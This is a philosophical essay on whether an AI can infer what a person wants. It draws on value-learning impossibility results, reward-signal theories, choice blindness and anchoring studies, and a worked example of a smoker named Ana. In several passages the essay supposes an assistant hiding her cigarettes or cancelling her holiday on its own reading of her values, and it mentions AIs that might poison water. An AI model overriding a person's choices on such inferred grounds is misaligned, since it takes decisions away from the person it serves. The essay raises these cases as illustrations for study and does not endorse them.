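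A preference for simple reward functions might only partly correct this. It favors "refraining is good" over "refraining is good in the morning and smoking is good in the evening", but "smoking is good" is just as simple. That reward function fits Ana's conduct if her planner picks the higher-scoring action in the evening and refrains in the morning regardless of the scores, perhaps because she is timid at work. That planner also averages 0.44. Effectiveness and simplicity together therefore don't determine whether Ana values health and lapses in the evening or values smoking and is too timid to smoke in the morning.

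Requiring that people do better than chance by their own standards doesn't help either. If refraining scores 1 and smoking scores −1, Ana gains a point each morning and loses it each evening, so she averages zero, the same as if she decided by tossing a coin. The requirement would therefore rule out the reading that most of her friends accept.

On a larger scale, the combination tends to pick out instrumental goals, which people pursue because they help with almost anything else. Ana goes to work, pays her bills, locks her door and keeps some savings. "Ana wants money" is a very simple reward function, and a fairly effective planner pursuing it would do much of what she does. The observer can attribute her spending on a holiday to a bias, and an assistant that accepted this account would cancel the holiday to save her money.

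Another option is to fix the planner and apply simplicity only to the rewards. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) assume a form of noisy rationality and look for the reward function that changes least often over time, or for one built from the fewest features. Their algorithm always finds the smallest possible number of changes. Since the planner is fixed, the degenerate pairs never arise. But this kind of planner does not allow for relapse. If Ana gave up smoking in March and started again in June, and no constant reward function fitted both periods, the method would treat this as a change in her values.

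### Alice

Armstrong responded to his impossibility result by looking at how people interpret one another. Ana's sister can decide that Ana has had a bad day without considering 4⁸¹ planners. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he suggests that people judge one another with fragments of models, such as "he's being silly" or "you won't get a promotion with that attitude", which come to mind briefly. On this view, a normative assumption is a way to access these fragments or to decide which of them to trust.

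He lists three ways to do it. One could look directly at a person's internal model, or watch for regret and surprise, which show that events have differed from what the model led her to expect. One could also treat some statements as more or less true reports of the model. He thinks a relaxed, sober person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than a worker with an insecure job speaking in front of the whole office.

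Ana's regret in the morning would then count as evidence that the evening cigarette was a mistake. The observer already knows all of her behaviour, including the regret. He adds the rule that regret indicates a mistake, rather than a performance for her sister's benefit. The rule is sensible but can fail, because people sometimes regret choices that weren't mistakes. For example, someone may regret going to bed early after hearing how good the party was.

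A later essay, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, explains why such rules usually go unnoticed. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. Anyone who knew her could find out which by seeing how she responds to his flirting or what she tells her closest friends. But an Alice who loves Bob could still act in every situation exactly as the money-loving Alice would. Armstrong calls her a perfectly plausible agent who isn't human by our models of what being human means.

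He concludes that learning people's values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People already interpret one another in much the same way. For instance, they largely agree on who is angry, and they largely agree that drink makes people less rational. So an AI could extract the assumptions people use to interpret one another and apply them to anybody.

This is close to Lewis's principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should look for attitudes that would be reasonable for someone with that person's life. The non-human Alice is much like the malevolent Ana, who signs over her flat in the hope of harming her nephew. Both interpretations fit all the behaviour, but Lewis and Armstrong reject them because they would make no sense to an ordinary person. Armstrong says that the parameters people use in judging each other "form part of a definition of human values", and that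 without them there are no human values in the world to learn. This is an interpretivist view, though he reached it from a theorem about machine learning.

Armstrong and Lewis differ over where the standard comes from. Armstrong proposes to extract the habits people actually have. Lewis asks which attitudes are reasonable given a person's evidence and history, and his imaginary interpreter knows every physical fact about her. Suppose everyone in Ana's town thinks smokers are merely weak, but they are wrong about Ana, who thought carefully about smoking years ago. A program that faithfully copied the town's habits would repeat the error. Lewis's interpreter could correct the error because it would know what Ana had thought about.

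A commenter on Armstrong's essay made a similar point. If Armstrong thinks that someone has one set of values but would conclude on reflection that she has another, an AI that has learned only his present way of judging will misjudge her values. It would also need to know the limits of his judgement. The commenter added that people's methods of inferring preferences, like the preferences themselves, can't be identified from behaviour. An observer who wants to learn how Ana's sister interprets people must first separate the sister's method from her mistakes in applying it.

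Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions was no easier than extracting the preferences, but he thought both problems could be solved. He hoped to look inside people's heads for models in which they label some outcomes as better than others. The commenter found this more specific but thought it faced the same difficulty. When Ana imagines what her sister wants, her brain contains a model of her sister's likes and dislikes, so someone still has to decide which labels are Ana's own.

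I think the objection is right about the theory, but it doesn't remove the practical advantage.

They need to be learned only once, while values have to be learned separately for each person. Many interpreters can also check one another's readings of the same conduct.

### Language models as interpreters

Language models may already have absorbed some of these habits, since the texts they learn from are full of people interpreting one another. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) tested this by asking several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict or simulate choices that real people had made between gambles. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people take the gamble with the highest average payoff, than to people's actual choices.

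The researchers also found that models and people draw closely matching conclusions about someone's preferences from her choices. Like the models, people tend to assume that others choose rationally. The models had apparently learned people's expectations of each other's behavior better than the behavior itself.

Much more capable models have since replaced these and may predict better. But the experiment shows that predicting a person's choices can differ from interpreting them as people would. A model that predicts Ana perfectly has her policy, but that policy doesn't determine her values. A model that interprets her as people would also attributes values to her, but it may share people's mistakes. Lewis thought that common sense expects only a little rationality. The volunteers in the restaurant study seem to support him, since they readily allowed for temptation, but that study used an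 obvious temptation, a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. Where the temptation is less obvious, people may credit one another with more rationality than Lewis supposed. An assistant that had learned from them how to interpret choices might take thirty evenings of smoking as evidence that the smoker values it, and order the cigarettes.

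## Whether anything inside a person settles what they want

An assistant that orders the cigarettes on those grounds is making a mistake only if there is a fact about what Ana wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out such a fact only if nothing except behaviour could make one reading of her true. But a realist can hope to find what she wants in her brain, body and past, and an opponent of realism has to argue that the search will fail.

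### Steiner's case against True Values

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, came to that view while trying to write about Goodhart's law, which states that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it. Scores on a test of 100 questions may correlate with how much pupils know, but a school that sets out to raise the scores may end up teaching only those 100 questions. Alignment researchers often formalise this by supposing that a person has a function V, her True Values, which scores possible worlds, and that an AI maximises some other function U that has so far correlated with V. Steiner decided that this picture made no sense for people because they have no V.

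Steiner argued that nobody can get values out of a person without first deciding which atoms belong to her, what surroundings to consider her in, and how to draw inferences from what she does there. They must also decide what to do when she says different things at different times, and how to extend the result to situations she has never met. Steiner thinks no way of making these choices is privileged, and different choices can lead to very different values. In Ana's case, even the choice of atoms matters. If the nicotine in her blood is part of her, then her craving at nine in the evening is her own desire. If the nicotine is part of her surroundings, the craving is closer to pressure from somebody else.

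One reader objected that all this shows only that good settings for a model of a person would be hard to find or define, and that such settings might exist anyway. The reader added that one version of Steiner's claim is true but boring, namely that no simple model built from beliefs and desires describes anyone exactly, so no settings of it are perfectly right. The interesting version is that no settings even come close, and the reader said Steiner hadn't argued for that. Steiner replied that he needed to be clearer about what he was claiming.

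The objection exposes a real gap, but it leaves out the possibility that several very different settings come equally close, which would suit Steiner's argument better. Ana is an example, because three readings predict her behavior equally well.

In a separate exchange, Steiner asked whether his own goal was to survive, given that he drives. He might want to survive but drive irrationally, because everyone around him drives and he has no feel for the statistics, or he might judge the risk well and have a more complicated goal than survival. Another reader answered that impossibility results like Armstrong and Mindermann's limit what an outsider can infer from behaviour, but do not show that values don't exist. The reader pointed out that we know much more about people than how they behave. We can infer a lot about what they probably want from the fact that natural selection produced them,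 and we could learn how intelligent they are from their brains.

Steiner replied that we can learn this from evolution only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want. Once we have interpreted some creatures, we can check how well our interpretations of others fit with those. He is right that a biologist who says that foxes want food has already interpreted foxes. But all evidence depends on assumptions. A thermometer reveals a fever only to someone who assumes that mercury expands steadily with heat, and nobody concludes from this that fevers aren't real. Steiner therefore needs his stronger claim, that no set of interpretive choices is privileged. He then proposed a way for AI systems to learn values without assuming a single true set, but a realist will first want the candidates for a privileged fact ruled out.

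### The thermostat's wiring

In an online discussion of how to define people's preferences precisely enough for an AI, a commenter doubted that examining the brain would be sufficient. The commenter gave the example of a thermostat, in which a metal spring opens or closes a switch. Nobody can tell from the spring alone whether the thermostat has the approximate goal of warming the room or cooling it, because that depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, whatever sends Ana to the corner shop counts as a desire for cigarettes partly because the shop sells them.

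The researcher on the other side of the discussion held that physical states are desires when they play the right role, and that those desires are real. The thermostat example is compatible with that view if the role extends beyond the skull. It is also compatible with realism about goals, because the wiring isn't a matter of interpretation, and two observers who disagree about what the thermostat is for can follow the cable. The example shows only that a full scan of Ana's brain might leave out something relevant.

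### A pattern in the reward signal

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on alignment, suggest looking at reward signals in the brain. They think people learn what they value from these signals, much as they learn about the weather from the sky. The signals are physical events, unlike the reward functions that observers attribute to people.

Wentworth and Lorell use an imaginary television to explain what, on this proposal, a person's beliefs about her values are about. The screen shows a strange object, which they call a squirgle. A program generates the images, and no squirgle exists anywhere else. A viewer can still learn about the squirgle and make mistakes about it, because the images are consistent with one another as views of a single object. Harry Potter doesn't exist either, but summarising all the books and films without the idea of a single boy would take far more words.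 Wentworth and Lorell say that a person's values are real in this sense, to exactly the extent that many of her reward signals can be described compactly as the output of one consistent valuation. They add that this is an empirical matter, and that a sceptic would be right about the values of anyone whose signals can't be compressed in this way.

Wentworth and Lorell can also use the account to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. If the screen shows one squirgle early on and a different one later, the squirgle has changed. If the viewer notices a feathery patch that was also in the earlier images, only his beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell count ageing and pregnancy as causes of real changes in values because both alter a person's reward signals for a long time. A man who thinks he values power, then finds that he can't bear to mistreat other people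 to get it, has learned something about his values, provided he would have felt the same way all along.

Signals can also be corrupt. If half of a television screen turns solid blue, the viewer will blame the television, since televisions often break like that. Wentworth and Lorell think someone who feels a drug rush should likewise conclude that the drug is interfering with the signal, because a sudden, total change of values is much less likely.

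A critic raised the case of rats that dislike a salty taste but find it rewarding once they are starved of salt. If values follow reward, the rats' values have changed, but the critic found it more illuminating to say that they valued keeping their bodies in balance throughout. The reply was that values change only when two valuations compress the signals better than one. Suppose a rat tastes salt 1,000 times, and its response flips between dislike and liking 20 times. An account on which its values keep changing has to list the flips, and since picking out one tasting in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, the list takes about 200. An account on which the rat likes salt whenever it is short of salt needs only one extra condition, which might take 30 bits. The second account is shorter, and on that account the rat's values never changed.

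The answer is good, but it works only if the data include how much salt is in the rat's body. Nobody could predict when the next flip would come from the reward signals alone, and the longer account might then be the best available. So whether the rat's values changed depends on what the data include, which is one of the choices Steiner said somebody has to make.

Drugs cause more trouble. Another commenter pointed out that some people say a drug hijacks them, while others say they like it and want more. The commenter thinks which one a person says depends on whether the idea of herself taking the drug seems good to her. The commenter also described someone whose allergy pill makes her more and more tired. At first she blames the pill, but eventually she stops caring about her work and just wants to go to bed. Wentworth and Lorell's theory can accommodate part of this, because a person's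 picture of the world includes herself, so Ana can value smoking and being a smoker differently. But that doesn't settle whether the lift she gets from nicotine reveals a value or is interference.

This problem has the same structure as the choice between planners. Ana's reward signals can come from values alone, from interference alone, or from a mixture. A rule that nicotine interferes makes the description of her longer, so it is justified only if it makes something else shorter. Facts about how nicotine acts on the brain explain the signals of millions of smokers at once. But facts about sugar also explain the signals of people eating cake, and hardly anyone would say that nobody really likes cake. In both cases, the chemistry can explain the signals without classifying any of them as interference.

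Even where compression works well, it may leave something open. One comparison from the discussion with readers is with a gas, whose temperature determines how widely its particles' velocities vary. Someone who knew every velocity could estimate the temperature but not determine it exactly, even though there is nothing else to learn about this simple gas. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.14 per cent with a million velocities along one direction, and about 45 per cent with ten. This isn't usually taken to mean that temperature is unreal. If Ana's values are like the temperature of the large gas, the remaining indeterminacy is too small to affect her shopping. If they are like the temperature of the small one, they may be compatible with both ordering the cigarettes and leaving them out.

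Wentworth and Lorell in effect take Dennett's idea of a real pattern and look for the pattern in reward instead of behaviour. This is progress, because reward signals might distinguish the interpretation of Ana as weak-willed from the one on which she calmly prefers to smoke. But a different thought experiment suggests that reward can't be all there is to her values. Suppose Ana's reward signals stop altogether, and someone gives her a device for programming new ones. She would presumably try to restore roughly what she had, and would have to consult her values to do it. The reply in defence of the theory was that she is like a messaging app that loses its database and restores it from temporary copies. The database is still the app's normal source of truth. That seems fair, but it implies that Ana has copies outside her reward signals, and these can disagree with the original.

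### Meat or dairy

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that some of a person's values lie outside reward, even if the brain works just as theories of reinforcement learning suggest. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now thinks, speaks and feels like someone with secular values. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz thinks Masha's old values survive in her state space, which is how she divides the possibilities into options and outcomes.

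A defender of reward could say that a state space merely reflects what someone values. Aronowitz accepts this for a robot in a hedge maze. Its designers first decide what to reward, then pick the state space that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computation needed to make them. A robot that must escape needs little more than a floor plan, but one that trims the hedges must represent their height. An observer could often guess a robot's job from its state space, but only because the designers chose the state space to suit the job.

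People's state spaces have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, which German speakers often don't do, and the French speakers were more likely to press the key at such moments. Aronowitz argues that if people's state spaces also carry information about values that reward doesn't contain, we should count them as part of what people value. On this view Masha is ambivalent, and she could resolve this by changing either her explicit values or how she plans lunch.

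The experiment supports only part of this argument. It suggests that a state space doesn't come from reward alone, but it doesn't show that the state space reflects what a person values. A French speaker who presses a key when someone turns a corner needn't care about corners. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiments on whether people's past values survive in how they divide up their options.

In Aronowitz's other main example, Hamza always chooses what he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters more to birds than the number of panes. If he regularly overlooks such things, Aronowitz would say he is ambivalent about birds. Others would say he loves birds but plans badly. Both descriptions fit the same reward signals and the same way of dividing up his options, so looking further inside his head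 won't decide between them. The same is true of Ana if she considers each evening whether to have one cigarette or two, but never whether to have any.

Butlin (2021) notes in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that people value things in many ways. They choose things, desire them and believe them to be good, their brains store learned values for actions and outcomes, and they are disposed to treat some stimuli as rewarding. An AI could learn any of these, and Butlin judges each as a target for alignment by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

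Butlin defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat stimuli as valuable when she learns what to value. Food, injury and some kinds of company matter to her from the start, while she has to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. Her reward function is fundamental in one sense, because she acquires her other values from it. Butlin sees some reason for optimism about using it as a target for alignment. A highly rewarding life would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little pain. Some researchers think progress in learning is itself rewarding, so such a life might also include knowledge and skill.

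Butlin's doubts are more serious. In standard reinforcement learning theory, reward reaches the agent from outside, but a human brain has to generate its own reward signals. If the agent is the part of the brain that receives these signals, a machine could give someone a highly rewarding life by stimulating their brain. Butlin also notes that people seem to learn values through several systems. If these systems use different reward functions, nobody has a single reward function, and people may have none if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice.

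Butlin's test is the same kind of normative assumption that was needed to infer values from behaviour. It chooses among facts about a person according to which of them it would be good for her to have satisfied. A realist can say that Ana's choices, her morning judgement that smoking is bad for her, and her brain's learned response to the smell of tobacco are all real, but these facts support different orders. A realist who says that only one of them is what she wants needs a reason for picking it, and Lewis would look for that reason in how people ordinarily use the word "want".

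### Explaining a choice nobody made

We could try asking Ana what she wants. People usually give a person's own word some authority on this, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* that people can sincerely explain choices they never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

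Participants spotted 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) straight away. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. Most people explained the swapped choice with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they did faces they had chosen. Some named features that only the rejected face had. A few gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the researchers exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

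Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect, but detection rates vary widely. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 27 of 160 swaps (17 per cent) at the time. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5 per cent of 264 altered ratings.

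Many people who say nothing about a swapped choice may have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose between photographs and swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. They identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked fewer than one pair each on average. Ten people had mentioned none of the swaps, and nine of them explained that they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, were also wider after unmentioned swaps than after pictures they had really chosen.

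The result was weaker in a second experiment, in which 23 people saw black-and-white portraits. Participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, though their pupils again widened. People who know about a trick can also work out afterwards where it must have happened. Grassi and colleagues have therefore shown that failing to mention a swap is poor evidence of failing to notice it, but not that everyone in the original study noticed. Social pressure probably matters too. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

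At most, choice blindness shows that people can invent reasons for a choice without realising it. Ana's explanation of why she smokes might then be made up on the spot, and so might her explanation of why she wants to stop. This counts against realists who think people can discover their desires by looking inward, but not against the existence of those desires. The experiment relies on such desires, because the researchers could describe a photograph as the wrong one only by assuming that the participant had preferred the other.

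Swapping the faces seems to have disturbed people's preferences temporarily rather than replaced them. Taya and colleagues asked people to rate every face after the experiment, and again about two weeks later. For ordinary choices that people hadn't explained, the chosen face scored 0.68 standard deviations higher than the rejected one in the first set of ratings. After a swap, the gap was only 0.38. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.54 for ordinary choices and 0.55 for swapped ones. Being told that they had picked the other face had moved people's ratings towards it, but on average they still preferred their original choice, and the effect had gone by the second rating. Only 25 people completed both sets of ratings, so this is modest evidence.

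### Sixteen dollars or fifty-six

A person might reliably prefer one thing to another and still have no fixed idea of how much she wants either. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products worth about $70 each on average. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device could make either answer binding, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Their social security numbers affected how much they said they would pay.

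| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers offered two to three and a half times as much as students with low ones. But over 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The irrelevant number changed their prices without changing these rankings.

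The students may just not have known what a keyboard was worth. To make sure participants knew what they were pricing, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant scream for 30 seconds. Some then considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents for hearing it again, some considered 50 cents, and the rest considered no figure. Next, they all named the smallest payment they would accept for screams of different lengths. On average, those who had started from 50 cents asked for about 60 cents, those who had started from 10 asked for about 40, and those given no figure asked for about 44. The researchers report that hearing more of the noise did not reduce the effect.

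They explain the results by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her social security number ends in 25, she is first asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, and she could answer either way. Once she says yes, she can hardly offer less for the rare one. From then on her answers are consistent, and an observer may think they come from a precise set of values that she had all along.

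Later evidence suggests that the effect is often smaller than this. *Replicating anchoring effects* (Collins) reports that Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated one of the original experiments in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and urged caution about striking first results. In a dispute over what counts as a failed replication, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that these new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. The broadest review, *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), analysed 53 studies and describes strong, consistent evidence in the earlier ones and weaker, less consistent effects in later ones. Some effect probably exists, but it would be unwise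 to rely on a threefold difference in price.

Any effect at all is a problem for a realist who thinks that each of Ana's wants has an exact strength, but not for one who thinks that wants are real but somewhat vague, like the boundary of a hill. The model of a range of prices is also realist, since the range exists before anyone asks. It implies that orderly choices give an assistant weaker evidence of what a person wants than they seem to. If Ana happened to pay £25 the first time she bought nicotine patches, she may sensibly compare other prices with that figure for years, although £12 would have served equally well as a starting point.

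### Choosing one and pricing the other

Preference reversals challenge the rankings too. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which people assessed two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People rated the first higher when they judged the candidates separately, but favoured the second when they saw the two side by side.

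A realist can easily explain this finding. Few people know whether 1,000 is a lot of jobs for a politician to bring, so a person who sees one candidate alone can't use the number properly. Comparing candidates supplies the missing information. In studies of this type, the separate judgements also come from different people, so nobody has contradicted themselves.

The classic version leaves less room for that reply. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected the effect came from poor experimental design. They removed the flaws they could think of, paid people according to their answers, and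 still found the effect.

Suppose Ana is offered two bets, a 90 per cent chance of £10 and a 20 per cent chance of £50. She chooses the first, but asks £8 to sell it and £12 to sell the second. No single ranking of the bets produces both responses. She could have made a mistake in pricing, because a question about money draws attention to the £50, or equally in choosing, because a choice between bets draws attention to the risk. To call either response the mistake, someone has to decide which way of asking reveals her preference.

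### The inner rational agent

Many economists who hope to help people get what they really want treat a person's choices as the product of her preferences and her errors, and try to remove the errors. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this the purification of preferences. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with what the agent is trying to do. Nothing in psychologists' accounts of how people attend, remember and compare implies that a consistent set of preferences would remain if the mistakes were removed.

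In one example, a cafeteria customer takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. She knows what cake and fruit are, and she need not have reasoned badly in either case. Whatever is at the front may simply appeal to her more. If so, an economist who corrects all her errors of reasoning still won't discover whether she prefers cake or fruit.

The criticism applies to much of the work on inferring values. In a decomposition, the planner is the shell and the reward function is what the inner agent wants. Programs that infer preferences and biases together do a kind of purification. Preference-based approaches dominate both the theory and the practice of AI alignment, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, so a lot depends on whether there is anything for purification to recover.

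Something inside a person clearly does settle many of their wants. The cafeteria customer wanted lunch on both days, and no arrangement of the counter would have made her choose something inedible. Nearly all of the business students ranked the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security numbers. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children who chose between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of the swaps. They also cite studies in which people noticed changes to their answers more readily when they felt strongly about the subject. The evidence on personal importance is mixed, however. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about one swap in ten at the time, whether or not the choice was relevant to them.

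Infante and his colleagues can accept that some wants are stable. They criticize the assumption that a person's preferences are complete and consistent, and a few stable wants don't make a complete set. A realist about goals doesn't have to make that assumption either. A realist can hold that Ana has inner states with definite contents, but that some of them conflict and nothing in Ana ranks them for every occasion. The experiments on faces, prices and bets are compatible with this kind of realism. An interpretivist would also expect their results if several interpretations of a person were equally good on minor matters.

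The two views differ over what makes Ana's firm wants hers, but both leave the assistant with the same practical difficulty. It can probably assume that she prefers healthy lungs to damaged ones and her own brand of cigarettes to others. But to decide tonight's order, it also needs to know how much harm to her lungs she would accept for an evening's smoking. People's answers to "how much" questions seem to change more easily than their rankings do, and Ana may never have had an exact answer to this one.

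## What it means for an AI's goals to match a person's if both are attributed

If Ana never had an exact answer, no assistant can match it. Someone might extend this thought into an argument that there is no fact about whether any AI is aligned with her:

1. An AI has motivational alignment with Ana only if its goals stand in the right relation to what she wants.
2. Interpretation fixes what Ana wants.
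3. Ana has several admissible interpretations, which disagree about what she wants. (An interpretation is admissible if it satisfies every constraint on good interpretation at least as well as its rivals.)
4. So there is no fact about whether an AI's goals match hers.

It is hard to deny that alignment relates an AI's goals to Ana's wants in some way, but the kind of relation is open to dispute. On Christiano's definition, an aligned AI is trying to do what Ana wants. It could do that without sharing any of her particular wants, so its goals need not be the same as hers.

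A realist about goals will deny that interpretation fixes what Ana wants, and so won't conclude that an AI has nothing to match. Interpretivists accept the premise, but it can mean two things. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson distinguish a realist kind of interpretivism, on which the interpreter tries to discover what a person wants, from an anti-realist kind, on which she projects wants onto a purely physical world or constructs them. If interpreters make up Ana's wants, an AI has nothing to match. But on the realist kind, there is still a fact about what Ana wants, even though it depends on interpretation.

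The premise that several interpretations are admissible has some support. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that if three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence all interpret someone charitably, they will undoubtedly interpret her in three different ways. This shows that charity as people ordinarily practise it gives several results, but not that the results are equally good, since one of the three may know more about her. Still, Lewis allowed for ties between imperfect compromises. Ana's evening cigarettes are a plausible example of a tie, though whether she wants to escape from a burning building is not.

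The argument fails at the last step. Nobody can name the minute Ana became a smoker, but if she has smoked a packet a day for ten years, she is one now, because she counts as one on every reasonable way of drawing the line. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, mentions a similar rule for desires. If several interpretations of a person tie for best, she has a desire if all of them attribute it to her and lacks it if none of them does. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether she has it.

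The same rule works for matches between an AI's goals and Ana's. A match is determinate if it holds on every admissible interpretation, determinately absent if it fails on every one, and indeterminate if it holds on some and fails on others. The premises therefore support only the weaker conclusion that there is no fact about whether the goals match when admissible interpretations disagree.

### The argument in reverse

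One of Steiner's readers objected that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem. Since there clearly is an alignment problem, the reader argued, there must be a fact about what the person wants. Steiner was not persuaded, because he didn't think the mere appearance of a fact counted for much when nobody can fit a unique utility function to human behaviour.

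The reader is right that the alignment problem requires some AIs to be definitely misaligned, but that requirement is easy to meet. An AI that poisoned Ana's water would frustrate her on every admissible interpretation, and AIs that might do such things are a large part of what worries alignment researchers. So there must be some facts about what she wants. It doesn't follow that there is a fact about what she wants overall, or about tonight's cigarettes. Steiner could accept that Ana wants clean water without accepting that she has True Values.

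Giving up True Values probably wouldn't remove the problem, either. Another of Steiner's readers observed that the usual warnings about optimising a proxy already assume the best case, in which the proxy has true values to approximate. If proxies are dangerous even then, dropping the assumption hardly makes them safe. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner restates the warnings without assuming True Values. On his account, people can compare inferred values only with other inferred values, so arguments that a proxy will diverge from the True Values become arguments that different sets of inferred values will diverge from one another. He adds that this resembles the True Values picture only on easy problems. That fits the rule about determinate matches, since an AI can proceed as if there were just one set of values wherever all the admissible sets agree.

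### What holds on every reading

Suppose Ana's assistant has a robot body and can do more than order the shopping. The scores below are invented for illustration. Each shows how far an action would advance what Ana wants, under one of the three readings, compared with doing nothing, which scores 0.

| The assistant's action | Values cigarettes, acts rationally | Values health, is weak-willed | Values both, and values deciding for herself |
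|---|---|---|---|
| Puts out a kitchen fire | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hides her cigarettes | −3 | 4 | −4 |
| Asks her in the morning how to treat evening cravings | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An assistant that aims to put out Ana's kitchen fires determinately matches her in that respect, and one that aims to start them determinately does not. If an assistant aims to keep cigarettes away from her, there is no fact about whether it matches her, because hiding them serves her on the interpretation that she is weak-willed and frustrates her on the other two.

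Alignment with Ana therefore comes in degrees. An assistant that puts out fires and asks about cravings is aligned with her on everything in the table. One that puts out fires and hides cigarettes is aligned with her about fires, but neither aligned nor misaligned about cigarettes. The first assistant has more determinate matches, even though there is no fact about what Ana wants in the evening.

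Asking Ana isn't the best action on every reading. The weak-willed Ana would gain 4 if the assistant hid her cigarettes and only 2 if it asked. So it is determinate that asking is better than doing nothing, but indeterminate whether hiding the cigarettes would be better still. The rational smoker's score of 1 also assumes that she answers candidly. If she told the assistant to lock the cigarettes away, out of the same habit that makes her tell her sister she will stop, asking could leave her worse off.

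How the assistant asks matters too. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that the usual method of asking people to choose between two options assumes they can always answer decisively. An assistant that makes Ana choose between "hide them" and "leave them" will record a preference even if she has none. Flanigan and Si model a person who judges an automated decision rule by several priorities, each of which has authority for her. Their findings suggest that letting such people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. They also argue that what some priorities imply in one case can depend on what happens in others. For instance, Ana might want the assistant to treat Tuesday's craving strictly only if it was lenient on Monday, and a question about Tuesday alone wouldn't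 reveal that.

Averaging across the readings gives an answer that depends on arbitrary units. If the assistant puts a weight of 70 per cent on the weak-willed reading and 15 per cent on each of the others, hiding the cigarettes scores 0.7 × 4 − 0.15 × 3 − 0.15 × 4 = 1.75 and asking scores 2, so it should ask. Doubling every score in the weak-willed column leaves that Ana's preferences and behaviour unchanged, but it raises the average for hiding to 4.55 and the average for asking to only 3.4, so the assistant should now hide them. The test for a determinate match avoids this problem because doubling a score never changes its sign.

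### Ana reversed

All these results depend on having just three readings. But each reading has a reversed version that fits Ana's behaviour equally well and is about as simple. In the reversed version of the weak-willed reading, Ana wants to ruin her lungs and lose her kitchen, even though she puts out fires as promptly as anyone.

| The assistant's action | Lowest score on the three readings | Score on the reversed reading |
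|---|---|---|
| Puts out a kitchen fire | 10 | −10 |
| Hides her cigarettes | −4 | −4 |
| Asks her in the morning | 1 | −2 |

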